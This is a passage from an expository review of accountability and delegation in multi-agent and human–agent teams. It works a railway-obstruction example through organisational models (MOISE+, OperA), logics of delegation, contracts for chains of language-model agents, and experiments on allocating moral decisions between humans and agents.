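The third line requires whoever is line controller to commit to giving the order to stop. The planning agent may commit to the same mission but does not have to, which matches its position in the example. The first line permits the duty manager to start the scheme. Once the scheme has been started, the drone and the controller must take part, and the planning agent may. An investigator should therefore check whether someone had started it that night.

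The order of the goals affects whether the controller's silence departs from the plan. An agent pursues a goal only after the team has achieved the earlier goals in the sequence. In failure A the drone never reported, so the controller's silence was consistent with the plan. In failure B the drone had reported, and the controller should have given the order. If the designer had put g1 and g2 in parallel, the controller's silence would have departed from the plan in both failures.

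None of this clears the controller in failure A, because the duty manager gave the whole task to the drone and the controller together. MOISE+ attaches duties to single roles and cannot record that two agents hold a task jointly. A designer could oblige both roles to commit to a shared mission, but that would still create two separate duties.

Two smaller features would help an investigator. A designer can rank missions, which would settle what a drone with two managers should do first. A plan can also have a success rate, which the system updates from experience. If the rate for the railway plan had been falling for months, whoever kept the plan in use had reason to doubt it.

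Hübner and colleagues assume that agents are autonomous, so an obligation in MOISE+ is a standard for judging what agents do and does not predict it. They do not cover how agents decide whether to obey.

### Contracts in OperA

OperA adds agreements between particular agents, with deadlines and consequences for breaking them. *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies* (Dignum, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) sets out an early version in three parts. The organisational model describes roles, norms, a common language and the scenes in which roles interact. The social model assigns agents to roles through social contracts, which resemble employment contracts and state the period, conditions and sanctions. The interaction model contains the contracts agents make with one another.

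In their example, a seller agrees to sell a bicycle for €500. The seller has two days to hand it over, after which the buyer has one day to pay. If the seller is late, the sale is off. If the buyer is late, the price goes up by €10. The contract has no clause for a buyer who then refuses to pay the €510, because a contract need not cover every case. The society's general norms would apply, and other members might expel the buyer.

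A contract for the railway could look like this, with invented time limits:

```
PARTIES: drone, controller, planning-agent
MONITOR: duty-manager

1. IF detects(drone, obstruction)
   THEN OBLIGED(drone, report BEFORE 5 seconds)
2. IF receives(controller, report)
   THEN OBLIGED(controller, order-stop BEFORE 20 seconds)
3. IF VIOLATION(controller, order-stop BEFORE 20 seconds)
   THEN OBLIGED(planning-agent, order-stop BEFORE 5 seconds)
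```

Clause 3 specifies which agent acts first, a decision that had been left to the duty manager. It also changes who can be accountable, because in failure B the planning agent would be given a task 20 seconds after the controller received the report. The planning agent would need some way to find out that the controller had missed the deadline, and so would the duty manager, who has no direct contact with the drone or the planning agent.

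The contract accounts for what agents know without describing their beliefs, because its conditions refer to what an agent detects or receives. In choosing these conditions, the drafter in effect decides who bears the risk of a bad sensor. Under clause 1, a drone that fails to detect the obstruction breaches no obligation. If the clause began "if there is an obstruction on the line", the same drone would be in breach however poor its camera was.

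Dignum and colleagues define a sanction as a further obligation that removes the violation when the agent fulfils it. This definition suits a late payment better than a collision between a train and a tree. They also treat agents as black boxes and leave to future research how to describe an agent's abilities when matching it to a role. For a drone from an outside supplier, that description may be the most important part of the social contract, because the duty manager relied on it.

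### Software for the three models

Researchers have built software around each of these models. Ferber, Michel and Baez reported in 2004 that hundreds of people had used MadKit, a platform based on AGR, to build applications. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier later described S-MOISE+, a framework designed to ensure that its agents keep to the constraints of a MOISE+ description. *OperettA* (Okouya and Dignum, 2008) presents a prototype tool for designing and analysing OperA organisations. These descriptions are all more than fifteen years old, so a designer should test what a current release enforces before relying on it.

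Software can enforce some rules more easily than others. A platform can refuse to deliver a message between agents that share no group, or refuse a role to an agent that already has an incompatible one. It cannot make a human controller press a button, but it can record when the obligation began and whether the order came in time. In accountability protocols built on such platforms, these records provide a basis for questioning the controller.

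## Recording who delegated which task to whom

To question the controller about a missing order, the duty manager has to show that giving it was the controller's task. MOISE+ and OperA can record that a role carries a duty, but not how the railway drone got its task. If the manager told the controller to stop trains when there is an obstruction, and the controller told the drone to watch the line, an investigator needs a record of both delegations.

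### Delegating a task and splitting it up

Stopping the train has two parts, the report and the order. Anyone can divide the job this way without assigning either part. Delegation begins when the controller tells the drone to watch, because the drone then has a task and the authority to fly over the line. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also distinguishes dividing a job from delegating it. In their view, delegation assigns responsibility and authority as well as work, and therefore raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

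Castelfranchi and Falcone's *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998) starts from the delegator's plan. An agent delegates when it needs another agent to do something and builds that into its own plan. They distinguish three kinds of delegation by how the other agent comes to act:

- In weak delegation, the delegator relies on something the other agent will do anyway. The other agent may not know about it. A controller who stays silent because the planning agent usually gives the order is delegating weakly.
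- In mild delegation, the delegator prompts the behaviour without asking for it. A controller might leave the desk, knowing that the planning agent steps in when nobody is there.
- In strict delegation, the delegator asks and the delegate agrees.

Only strict delegation clearly gives the other agent a task, so only it can make that agent accountable. The weaker kinds still help an investigator, because they describe how people come to rely on a machine that has no duty to help them.

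Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that an agent always delegates an action together with its goal. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, find this too rigid, because a manager may ask for a result and leave the method open, or ask for an action without mentioning its purpose. They also object that the theory does not cover delegation to groups.

### Actions, results and groups

Norman and Reed build their logic on two operators, given here in a slightly simplified notation:

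- S(x, A) means that agent x is responsible for bringing about the state A.
- T(x, α) means that agent x is responsible for action α being done, by x or by someone else.

A delegator who wants x to act in person can write T(x, α by x).

The choice of operator can decide whether the controller failed. Suppose the drone misses a fallen tree, but the controller sees it on a trackside camera and orders the train to stop. The train keeps going because it also needs the drone's report before it will stop. The controller did what the manager asked if the manager delegated the action, T(controller, order), but not if the manager delegated the result, S(controller, stopped). A spoken instruction to "deal with any obstructions" could mean either.

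Instructions to groups are ambiguous in a different way. "All of you stand up" is addressed to each member, while "someone shut the door" needs only one of them to act. Norman and Reed give a weak and a strong reading of each kind of instruction, using Alice and John as the group. R stands for "the timesheets are complete" and P for "a presentation is ready".

| Instruction | Formula | Consequence |
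|---|---|---|
| Each of you, separately | S(Alice, R) ∧ S(John, R) | If John fails, Alice has nothing to answer for |
| Each of you, jointly | S(Alice, S(Alice, R) ∧ S(John, R)) ∧ S(John, S(Alice, R) ∧ S(John, R)) | Alice must also see that John does his part, and he must see that she does hers |
| One of you, with no joint duty | S(Alice, P) ∨ S(John, P) | If nobody acts, neither can be singled out |
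| One of you, jointly | S(Alice, S(Alice, P) ∨ S(John, P)) ∧ S(John, S(Alice, P) ∨ S(John, P)) | Both must see that at least one of them does it |

They prefer the joint readings, which require members to take account of one another. A general version sets a minimum number of members. For example, if at least two of three colleagues must attend a meeting and one of the two who agreed to go falls ill, the third can work out that she has to go.

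MOISE+ could not express the duty manager's joint allocation to the controller and the drone. The formulas in the table do not quite fit it either, because they give every member the same job, whereas the drone has to report and the controller has to give the order. But the two operators are flexible enough to describe it:

```
S(controller, T(drone, report) ∧ T(controller, order))
∧ S(drone, T(drone, report) ∧ T(controller, order))
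```

Each agent is now responsible for both parts. The controller should therefore have noticed the drone's silence in failure A. In failure B, the drone reported but nobody gave the order. The drone falls short here too, because it had to make sure the controller acted. That is a harsh demand on a drone that can only send a report. A manager who does not want to make this demand should delete the controller's order from the second line.

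### Does whoever acts through another act himself?

A legal maxim holds that *qui facit per alium facit per se*, or roughly that whoever acts through another acts himself. Norman and Reed take it over from the logician Brian Chellas as a pair of axioms:

```
S(x, S(y, A)) → S(x, A)
S(x, T(y, α)) → T(x, α)
```

If x is responsible for y's being responsible for something, then x is responsible for it too. They describe delegation as a transfer of responsibility, but under these axioms the delegator keeps what the delegate receives. They illustrate the process with an agent x whose position obliges it to submit a report:

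1. Agent x has no resources to write the report but has authority over agent y.
2. It tells y to see that someone submits the report. If both know about the authority, this instruction commits y to the task.
3. Agent y keeps to a plan for carrying out the instruction, and does so. Following the philosopher C. L. Hamblin, Norman and Reed call this whole-hearted satisfaction. It excludes results that come about by accident, so if a power cut stopped the train, the controller would not have satisfied the instruction.
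4. It follows that x is responsible for y's being responsible, S(x, T(y, α)). By the maxim, x has therefore met its own obligation.

The last step works only if y succeeds. Norman and Reed use a logic of successful action, in which S(x, A) implies that A is true. If the train hits the tree, S(controller, stopped) is false, and so is the same formula for the drone and the manager. An investigator can therefore use the maxim to identify who can claim to have done a task through someone else, but not who is responsible for a task that nobody did. For that, the investigator needs to know which commitments the agents did not meet. In the example, y has not met its commitment to x, and x still owes the report to the organisation.

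Some logicians reject the maxim's premise. In a theory by Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff, every combination of the agents' choices has to be possible, so no agent can ensure that another makes a particular choice. S(x, S(y, A)) is therefore false whenever x and y are different agents, and the maxim never applies. This seems reasonable when y is a human controller, who can always refuse, but less convincing when y is a drone that does whatever its operator commands.

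Time causes a further difficulty. Norman and Reed imagine a consultant who releases a patient from a secure psychiatric ward. The patient goes home and murders his family. With F for "at some point in a possible future", there are two ways to extend the maxim:

```
Weaker:    S(x, F S(y, A)) → S(x, F A)
Stronger:  S(x, F S(y, A)) → F S(x, A)
```

On the weaker version, the consultant is responsible for making the murders possible. This could support a charge of negligence, depending on what the consultant could have foreseen. On the stronger version, the consultant may be responsible for the murders themselves. Norman and Reed think few legal systems would accept this, and adopt the weaker version. By the same reasoning, a duty manager who puts an untrained controller on the night shift is responsible for making a collision possible, which is a different charge from causing one.

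The maxim is therefore reasonable when the delegate does what the delegator asked, but it is a poor guide to anything else the delegate does.

A delegate may also pass the task on, and the same four steps then apply between the delegate and the next agent. A delegator who has chosen y for its skill can forbid this by adding a condition:

```
T(y, α) ∧ ¬S(y, T(z, α))    for every agent z other than y
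```

Other agents may still have the task, as long as y did not give it to them. A delegator can also require y to pass the task on, as when a customer tells a builder to find a competent plasterer.

### The power to delegate

In Norman and Reed's logic, an instruction commits the delegate only in a suitable context, such as a known relation of authority, but the logic does not describe that relation. Dignum and Dignum (2018), in *A Logic of Agent Organizations*, do describe it. They work only with states, so the action of giving an order becomes the state "ordered". Their definition of the power to delegate needs four expressions, again in simplified notation:

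- C(a, r, φ): agent a, acting in role r, is capable of bringing about φ. It controls facts that would make φ true. A role can add to the capabilities an agent already has.
- incharge(O, r, φ): in organisation O, role r is in charge of φ.
- dep(O, r, q): an agent in role r can request or demand results from an agent in role q.
- play(a, r, O): agent a plays role r in organisation O.

The definition reads:

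```
if   dep(O, r, q) ∧ incharge(O, r, φ) ∧ play(a, r, O)
then C(a, r, incharge(O, q, φ))
```

If a role is in charge of a result and can make demands on a second role, whoever plays the first role can put the second role in charge of that result. Being in charge is a state of the world, and an agent can be capable of putting someone in charge, just as it can be capable of switching on a signal.

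The chain on the railway looks like this:

```
dep(O, manager, line-controller)
dep(O, line-controller, observer)
incharge(O, manager, reported ∧ ordered)
```

The duty manager can put the line controller in charge of both the report and the order. The controller can then put the observer (the drone's role) in charge of the report. The definition gives the controller no power to make the drone photograph embankments, because nobody put the controller in charge of photographs.

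The relation dep is transitive, so the manager can also demand results from the drone, even though they share no group in the AGR encoding and cannot exchange messages. Dignum and Dignum explain that the relation describes where tasks end up. An instruction may still have to go down the chain of command one level at a time.

In Dignum and Dignum's logic, a role in charge of a result also has the "initiative", meaning that some agent playing the role will eventually attempt the result or attempt to put another role in charge of it. Because this is a prediction rather than a duty, the logic cannot represent a controller who is in charge and never does anything, which is what an investigator needs to describe. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so an order given the next morning would count. Dignum and Dignum acknowledge that a richer model would oblige the agent to take the initiative, but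 leave that for later work.

Since passing a task on counts as taking the initiative, roles could also pass a task around in a circle. Dignum and Dignum's case study of the Dutch gas market shows how an organisation can come to allow this. A monopolist had been in charge of providing gas and could make demands on a trader, a shipper and a local transport manager. When the government opened the market, the monopolist's role disappeared, and nobody was in charge of the overall result. Dignum and Dignum put all three remaining roles in charge of it and let each make demands on the others. This is flexible, but each role could now pass a task to the next without anyone doing it.

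Dignum and Dignum also define a supervising duty, under which a delegator has to take a task back when the delegate fails. If a programmer falls ill, the project leader has to find someone else or write the module personally. The formula is narrower than this example because the duty returns to the delegator only if the delegate has attempted the task. Under the paper's abbreviations, the formula also requires the attempt to succeed in at least one possible next state and to fail in all of them, which is impossible. They presumably meant that the attempt fails in the state that actually follows.

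### The controller leaves the order to the planning agent

A variant of failure B adds an unauthorised step. After the drone reports an obstruction, the controller is busy with another line and leaves the order to the planning agent. The duty manager has not allowed this, and the controller has no authority over the planning agent. Neither the controller nor the planning agent gives the order.

If the controller said nothing, this was at most weak delegation, and the planning agent acquired no task. If the controller sent a request, the outcome is the same in Norman and Reed's logic, because the request carried no authority. In both cases, the controller's commitment to the manager remains unmet. If the railway company originally gave the manager the task, the manager's commitment to the company is also unmet.

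The planning agent could have prevented the collision, so it would be responsible in the strategic sense that Yazdanpanah and colleagues use. Norman and Reed require more than the ability to prevent an outcome. They argue that a girl who decides not to forbid people to throw mud pies is not thereby responsible when somebody throws one at her. Likewise, a planning agent that declines to take on the stop order is not thereby responsible for the collision.

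The Logic of Agent Organizations does not settle whether the controller can put the planning agent in charge. Its definition does not give the controller this power, because there is no dep(O, line-controller, planner). But the definition states only sufficient conditions for having the power, so the controller might have it in some other way. To rule this out, a designer must add that an agent has the power only under these conditions. The controller then remains in charge, and trying to hand over the task does not count as an attempt, because Dignum and Dignum require an agent to be capable of what it attempts.

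The two logics differ more if the controller did have authority over the planning agent and the manager had allowed the delegation:

| | Norman and Reed | Logic of Agent Organizations |
|---|---|---|
| No authority: controller | Commitment to the manager unmet | Still in charge, given the designer's addition |
| No authority: planning agent | No commitment | Not in charge |
| With authority: controller | Commitment to the manager unmet | Has taken the initiative by delegating; the definitions do not settle whether it is still in charge |
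| With authority: planning agent | Commitment to the controller unmet | In charge |

Norman and Reed's treatment is safer for a control room because a controller who delegates a task remains responsible for it. In the Logic of Agent Organizations, a designer would have to add a rule that the delegator stays in charge of the task until the delegate has completed it.

Suppose instead that the planning agent had followed an unauthorised request and the train had stopped. The controller would have met the commitment through another agent, but if the manager had forbidden the controller to pass the order on, doing so would still have been a breach. An investigator should record the success and the breach separately, since the same shortcut may fail next time.

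### Chains of language-model agents

Software agents built on language models already divide jobs among themselves, and a sub-agent may pass part of its job to another company's agent. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that current systems rely on simple rules of thumb for this. In their framework, an agent that hands on a task should:

1. Check in advance that it can verify the outcome. If the task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator splits it further.
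2. Specify the roles, the resource limits, how often the delegate must report and what proof of ability it needs.
3. Agree a contract that covers verification, penalties for the delegate and compensation if the delegator cancels. The contract also fixes whether the delegate may set its own sub-goals.
4. Pass on only the permissions that the sub-task needs. Further permissions determine what the delegate may grant to others.
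5. Monitor the work and withdraw permissions if the delegate behaves suspiciously.
6. Verify the result and give the delegate a signed receipt.

Suppose agent A delegates a task to B, and B delegates part of it to C. A has no contract with C and may not be able to observe it, so B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. A checks B's own work and whether B checked C's properly. If C's mistake costs A money, A holds B liable, and B seeks compensation from C. This arrangement turns the old maxim into a contract term and, unlike Norman and Reed's axioms, applies when the task has failed.

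Long delegation chains are harder, because a person who gives an assistant a job cannot be expected to audit an agent five steps away. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. On the railway there is no time to stop and ask, so someone would have to accept liability before the shift begins. They also suggest that delegates deposit money before they start work, which is better suited to a faulty data analysis than to a train crash.

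In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) argues that neither the orchestrator nor its sub-agents bear clear responsibility in these chains. The orchestrator has nominal authority but sees little of the sub-agents' reasoning, and the sub-agents control what happens but do not know the wider context. Solozobov expects responsibility to be impossible to attribute without shared records of delegation, and increasingly hard to attribute even with them as chains get longer and branch. Outside suppliers add to the problem, because an orchestrator cannot compel disclosure of how a commercial model reached a decision.

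This claim is too strong if "responsible" means holding the task. A company can decide in advance that whoever operates the orchestrator is liable for everything it delegates, even if the orchestrator can see little of that work. Solozobov accepts that strict liability requires evidence only of what the agents did and what resulted. Poor visibility matters more for blame, which depends on what an agent knew. It would be unfair to blame an orchestrator for a sub-agent's misreading that it could not detect. Its designers may still be to blame for letting it give important work to agents it could not monitor.

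Most of these claims are untested. Tomašev and colleagues present their framework as a proposal, and Solozobov describes the suggested records as analytical constructs that nobody has implemented. Dignum, Dignum and their collaborators have used their logic to describe robot football and crisis management as well as the gas market. These examples show that the logic can describe varied organisations, but not that it assigns responsibility well.

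Kim and colleagues measured coordination failures in teams of language-model agents, but they did not test whether contracts or signed reports would have prevented them. Tomašev and colleagues cite medical research that attributes many errors to the way senior staff supervise. A senior doctor may overestimate what a junior knows and give instructions that are too vague, and the junior may not dare to question them. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar problems among artificial agents, which tend to comply with requests.

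### The minimum record of a delegation

Solozobov would have each record of a delegation include the task and its constraints, what the delegate may do, and who produced which part of the result. The controller's unauthorised step shows why an investigator also needs to know whether the delegate accepted the task and whether it could pass it on. A minimum record for the railway could have seven entries, completed here with invented details:

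| Entry | Manager to controller | Controller to drone |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Duty manager; tonight's line controller, by name | Tonight's line controller, by name; drone, by serial number |
| Task | A result: the train has stopped | An action: report any obstruction |
| Authority | May order any train on the line to stop | May fly over the line and send alarms |
| Limits | Must order the stop within 20 seconds of a report | Must stay within the railway boundary |
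| Acceptance | Controller signs on at 22.00 | Drone confirms the instruction and passes a self-test |
| Right to pass it on | The watching, but not the order | None |
| Expiry | 06.00, or when the relief controller signs on | When the controller's shift ends or the battery runs low |

Neither logic requires the delegate to accept a task. In Norman and Reed's, an instruction backed by authority is enough to commit the delegate, and in Dignum and Dignum's, a superior puts a role in charge. A drone with its radio switched off could therefore have a task without having received the instruction. Under Royakkers and colleagues' definition, an agent is to blame only if it knew it had the task, and a recorded acceptance is good evidence that it knew.

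The expiry entry should also specify what happens to the task when the delegation ends. When the drone's battery runs low, the task of watching should return to the controller, and the drone should notify the controller. Otherwise the controller will keep relying on a drone that has flown home. At a change of shift, the relief controller has to delegate the task again, because the drone accepted it from someone who has left.

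If the controller had tried to fill in a third column for the planning agent, the manager's record would have shown that the controller could not pass on the order, and the authority entry would have been blank.

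## Allocating decisions between humans and agents as conditions change

From 22.00 to 06.00, a controller has the task of stopping trains, but conditions can change much sooner. The controller may be watching one line at midnight and five at 02.00, and the object on the track may be a branch or a person. Dynamic task allocation moves tasks between team members during the work. A team design pattern is a reusable description, made in advance, of who does which work in a human–agent team and how this changes over time.

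*Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* applies these patterns to moral decisions, which can be right, wrong or somewhere in between. Its premise is that nobody is likely to build a machine soon, if ever, that makes proper moral decisions in every situation. The team therefore has to involve a human at the right moments, and the patterns differ mainly in who notices those moments.

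### Direct and indirect work

Direct work brings a team closer to its goal. On the railway, watching the line, reporting an obstruction and ordering a stop are all direct work. Indirect work makes the team better at reaching its goal without bringing it any closer:

| Indirect work | What the agent does | Railway example |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | Waits for requests to step in, and may do something else meanwhile | The controller deals with another line until the drone calls |
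| Supervision | Monitors other agents for events that require intervention | The controller watches the drone's camera feed |
| Handover | Passes on progress, threats and context when a task changes hands | The drone sends a picture and the distance to the train |
| Moral supervision | Recognises that a situation is morally sensitive | Someone notices that the object on the line could be a person |
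| Explaining the moral context | Tells the decision-maker what is at stake | The planning agent warns that an emergency stop could injure standing passengers |
| Value elicitation | Draws out people's moral values and transfers them to a machine | The duty manager states how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a small risk |

Noticing that a decision is morally sensitive and making that decision are separate tasks, and a machine may be able to help with only one. An ordinary artificial agent can do neither. A partial moral agent can support a human in one or both. A full moral agent could do both alone, at least as well as a human.

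The diagram of a pattern is a row of frames. In each frame, agents lift blocks that represent their work, and two agents under one block are doing that work together. Arrows between frames mark changes of allocation, and a dashed arrow shows which agent starts the change. This helps an investigator because the MOISE+ entries for the railway state when a duty applies, but not who decides that it now does.

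### The human notices and decides

In one of the paper's two scenarios, drones search an area for people who behave suspiciously or match a description. They can profile a person, by classifying appearance and movements, and can also issue a warning. Profiling invades privacy, but failing to profile someone may let an attack happen. When a human makes all the moral decisions, the work goes like this:

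1. The drones search on their own. A human operator supervises their work and also watches for morally sensitive situations.
2. The operator sees that a drone intends to profile someone, and halts it.
3. The operator decides whether to profile the person, and the drone resumes its search.

The drones need no moral competence, but they must be able to stop and resume at any time. The operator must anticipate each sensitive decision and understand what is at stake. If the operator has too many drones to track, the team profiles or warns people too often or too rarely. Operators with too little to do become drowsy or distracted. In both cases, a drone may profile someone before the operator notices there is a decision to make.

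### The machine explains what is at stake

The human has less work if they stop supervising routine tasks and watch only for morally sensitive situations. But they then know less about what is happening, so the machine has to explain it.

The paper illustrates this with a surgical robot. During an operation, a complication threatens the patient's welfare, and the doctor interrupts to treat it. The robot has information that the treatment could reduce the patient's quality of life more than the patient's stated wishes allow. It repeats those wishes and explains how each option would affect quality of life. The doctor then decides with more information instead of acting on instinct.

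The robot has to be a partial moral agent, because it must select the morally relevant facts. The doctor still has to notice sensitive decisions in time. The example does not show the doctor doing this, since the doctor interrupted for a medical reason and only the robot detected the conflict of values. If the doctor had not interrupted, the pattern would not have required the robot to raise the conflict.

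Watching only for morally sensitive situations may also be as tiring as watching everything, or so uneventful that attention drifts. The explanation may unintentionally sway the doctor. The paper calls the result a responsibility gap, but it looks more like a responsibility void, because the doctor and the robot's designers both contributed to the decision and their shares are unclear.

### The machine raises the alarm and both decide

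A surgeon who does not need to watch the operation at all can stand by and do other work:

1. The robot operates and checks whether any coming decision is morally sensitive.
2. It finds one, such as a step that could affect the patient's quality of life in an unexpected way, and calls the surgeon.
3. It hands over the state of the operation and explains the moral context.
4. The surgeon joins by remote control, and they decide together. The robot supplies information, and may rule out some options or recommend those that turned out well in the past.

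The surgeon has to be available and to understand the moral implications quickly. The robot has to recognise every sensitive decision, even if it cannot resolve it. If it misses one, it raises no alarm and the surgeon has no chance to intervene. The handover also takes time that a bleeding patient may not have. Even when the handover goes well, the surgeon sees the case largely as the robot presents it and may do little more than approve the robot's suggestion.

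### Humans settle the values beforehand

Humans can also do their part before the work begins. In the surveillance scenario, they state the values that should govern profiling and warnings, and designers build these into the drones' decision model. The drones then search, recognise sensitive situations and decide alone. Humans return only to state their values again, perhaps after each decision or after a much longer period.

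This pattern requires a full moral agent, and the paper describes the pattern as impossible to implement effectively with the technology of 2020. Its advantage is that people can trace each decision back to a controlled elicitation session. An investigator could start from that session but would still have to work out what went wrong. If a drone wrongly warned an innocent person, the people who stated the values may have expressed them badly, the designers may have modelled them badly, or the values may have changed since.

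### Too many patterns

Designers can nest and combine patterns. For example, they could also use value elicitation to equip the partial moral agent that raises the alarm, and they can elicit values in several ways, such as asking people to choose between fixed options. The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. The paper suggests two ways to deal with this. Designers can list every combination and discard those ruled out by theory, technology or testing, but they first need to decide which basic patterns to combine. Or they can solve one problem and generalise the solution, at the risk of overlooking better solutions.

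The patterns also assume that moral decisions are suitable work for a human–agent team, so they are no use for arguing with someone who thinks machines should have no part in such decisions. They do not define legal responsibility, but they can show lawmakers what a policy would permit, for instance whether humans could exercise control by stating values in advance.

Van Stijn (2021), in *Moral Decision-Making in Medical Hybrid Intelligent Systems*, objected that the language of the 2020 patterns could barely express humans' cognitive needs and that nobody had yet used it to design a system. The first gap is serious because most of the failures above come from tired, bored or overloaded people. Van Stijn developed patterns for a digital assistant in diabetes care and reported, based on a survey, that researchers from different disciplines could use them.

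A single allocation may also not suit every part of a task. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) presents patterns for a human who supervises a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. In one, the system proposes tasks and the human selects among them. In another, the human sets goals and can override the system only after it has begun to act. Two naval experts tried both and had no clear preference, so the researchers combined them into a pattern in which the system gathers information largely by itself and carries out routine manoeuvres, but refers safety-critical or escalatory actions to the human. Two further experts assessed the combined pattern and also preferred different degrees of automation for different steps. This is an early result, since only four experts took part and the design is still at the concept stage.

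In the combined pattern, the system carries out a critical action after the human approves it or after a visible countdown, the "time-to-veto", runs out. Both cases count as human-approved, which matters for accountability because an operator may be looking at another screen when the countdown ends. Van Tuijn and colleagues do let designers lock critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to autonomous execution during a mission, and they warn that operators may become confused about who is in control.

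### Seven health professionals and too few beds

A 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues tested three patterns that differ somewhat from the four above. In a simulated emergency unit during a pandemic, seven health professionals each had to send patients to intensive care, to a ward or home. There were too few beds to follow the medical guidelines every time, and patients got worse while they waited.

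Each professional first worked alone on 16 patients and then did a round with each of three artificial agents:

- An adviser recommended care and supplied statistics, and the professional made every decision.
- A dividing agent gave morally difficult patients to the professional and took the rest. The professional could change the division.
- An autonomous agent decided about all the patients, using values that the professional had stated in a questionnaire. The professional could watch but not intervene.

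The participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Participants felt most in control with the adviser. With the dividing agent, most found it hard to keep an overview, because they could no longer use the beds it had filled. Nobody was comfortable with the autonomous agent. Although they had supplied its values, they felt neither in control of its decisions nor responsible for them.

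The agents could explain themselves, but the participants hardly used the explanations while working. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Afterwards, all the participants called the explanations useful.

Some participants also trusted the agents too much. When the adviser disagreed with them, many took this as a reason to change their minds and assumed that its advice reflected what doctors generally decide. One said that the other doctors "probably know best". The researchers had derived the advice from the choices of ten people who were not experts. In a real hospital, an inquiry would find that a professional had made the decision, even though that professional had deferred to a medical consensus that did not exist.

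Everyone worked with the agents in the same order, so practice and tiredness may have affected the comparison. One person also missed the round with the dividing agent. The interviews are good evidence of how supervision can go wrong, but seven people are too few to show how often it does.

### Feeling in control and following the guidelines

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) ran a quantitative experiment with a similar simulation in February 2021. The 21 participants, who had no medical background, worked first alone and then with the three kinds of agent in random order. Each round had 16 patients, three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. When patients had similar scores, the dividing agent passed them to the human. If it could not give a patient the level of care it preferred, it alerted the human, who could then take over that patient.

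The researchers measured control in three ways:

| Kind of control | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Participants' ratings of their control and of their contentment with decisions | No significant difference between the rounds |
| Normative | Share of decisions that complied with the ethical guidelines, according to an experienced ambulance nurse | 54% overall; highest with the dividing agent, then the adviser; the autonomous agent was no better than people alone |
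| Moral | Match between decisions and the values the participant had stated | Close to zero in every round |

According to the paper's summary, participants could exercise more control with the adviser and the dividing agent. Their compliance with the guidelines supports this, but how much control they felt they had does not. An investigator relying on a supervisor's own account would therefore have missed the difference between the teams.

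The compliance scores also have weaknesses. The nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were left. A participant might have broken the guidelines for one patient by keeping an intensive-care bed free to save someone sicker. All participants worked alone first, so some of the improvement with the adviser and the dividing agent may come from practice. The autonomous agent's poor result reflects its simple scoring formula as much as its autonomy.

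One of the paper's own examples shows how that formula used people's values. A single male librarian aged 28 has moderate symptoms, worth 2 points, and low fitness. The participant prefers to give scarce care to older people, women, married people and care workers. These preferences and his low fitness add up to −4, which the agent divides by five:

2 − 4/5 = 1.2

Patients who score below 2 go home. If the participant's questionnaire answers had shown the opposite preferences about gender, marriage and profession, the patient would have scored 2.4 and been given a ward bed, if one was free.

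It is unclear whether participants' answers to direct questions captured their values. Their decisions did not match the values they stated, and van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that the questions did not make them think deeply enough. But the autonomous agent was designed to apply those stated values, and its decisions did not match them on the same measure either. The measure was therefore probably flawed, perhaps because symptoms outweighed everything else.

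### When people leave a decision to the machine

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, studied how readily people take a decision back from a robot. Their 72 participants, recruited from a university and personal contacts, worked with simulated firefighting robots to rescue people from a burning building. The robot estimated the moral sensitivity of each important decision on a scale from 0 to 6. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the robot gave the decision to the participant. Otherwise, it made the decision itself. The participant could always overrule this allocation.

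The estimates came from regression models. Professional firefighters helped choose the factors, and 54 survey respondents rated the sensitivity of different situations. For the decision to send in firefighters to rescue a victim, the model was:

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

R is the number of minutes before the building collapses. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold, and D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. Each is 0 otherwise. If the building is dangerously hot and the victim is far from the source, T and D are both 0, and the estimate rises from 3.97 with 50 minutes left to 5.47 with 20 minutes left.

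Every participant worked with two robots. The less autonomous one had a threshold of 3.5, so it would hand the decision to the human in both situations. The more autonomous one had a threshold of 5.0, so it would keep the decision at 50 minutes and hand it to the human at 20. The thresholds were chosen to fall on either side of 4.2, the point at which survey respondents became uncomfortable with a machine deciding.

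A third of the participants saw only basic information about the allocation, including the estimate. Another third also saw how much each factor contributed to the estimate, and the rest saw the possible consequences of each option.

The less autonomous robot gave people 71% of the decisions, and the more autonomous one gave them 19%. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed the difference. Of these, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one, and 5 had no preference. Participants as a whole trusted the less autonomous robot more on moral matters and agreed with its allocations more often, but they considered the two equally competent.

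The more autonomous robot kept decisions between 4.2 and its threshold of 5.0, which the survey respondents would have wanted a human to make. Participants took back only 27% of these on average, though individuals varied widely. When participants could see the possible consequences, they took back more decisions, particularly the more sensitive ones. The overall association between explanation type and interventions was statistically clear but small.

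Verhagen and colleagues also gave each participant a score for meaningful human control, which was the lowest of their five results for felt control, awareness of the situation, understanding of the robot, appropriate intervention and felt responsibility. The average score was 51% with the less autonomous robot and 47% with the more autonomous one. This small difference should be interpreted carefully because the measure of appropriate intervention favours the less autonomous robot. A participant who accepted every allocation without thinking would have made no errors on that measure with the less autonomous robot, but would have lost marks with the more autonomous one for every decision between 4.2 and 5.0.

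### What a simulation can show

A simulation lets researchers give many people the same emergency and change only the allocation of decisions, which no hospital or fire brigade could do. It can show that people miss interventions, ignore explanations or defer to bad advice, but it is much weaker evidence of how often trained professionals would do so with real lives at stake. Sessions of an hour or two also cannot reproduce the months without an alarm that might make a railway controller stop paying attention.

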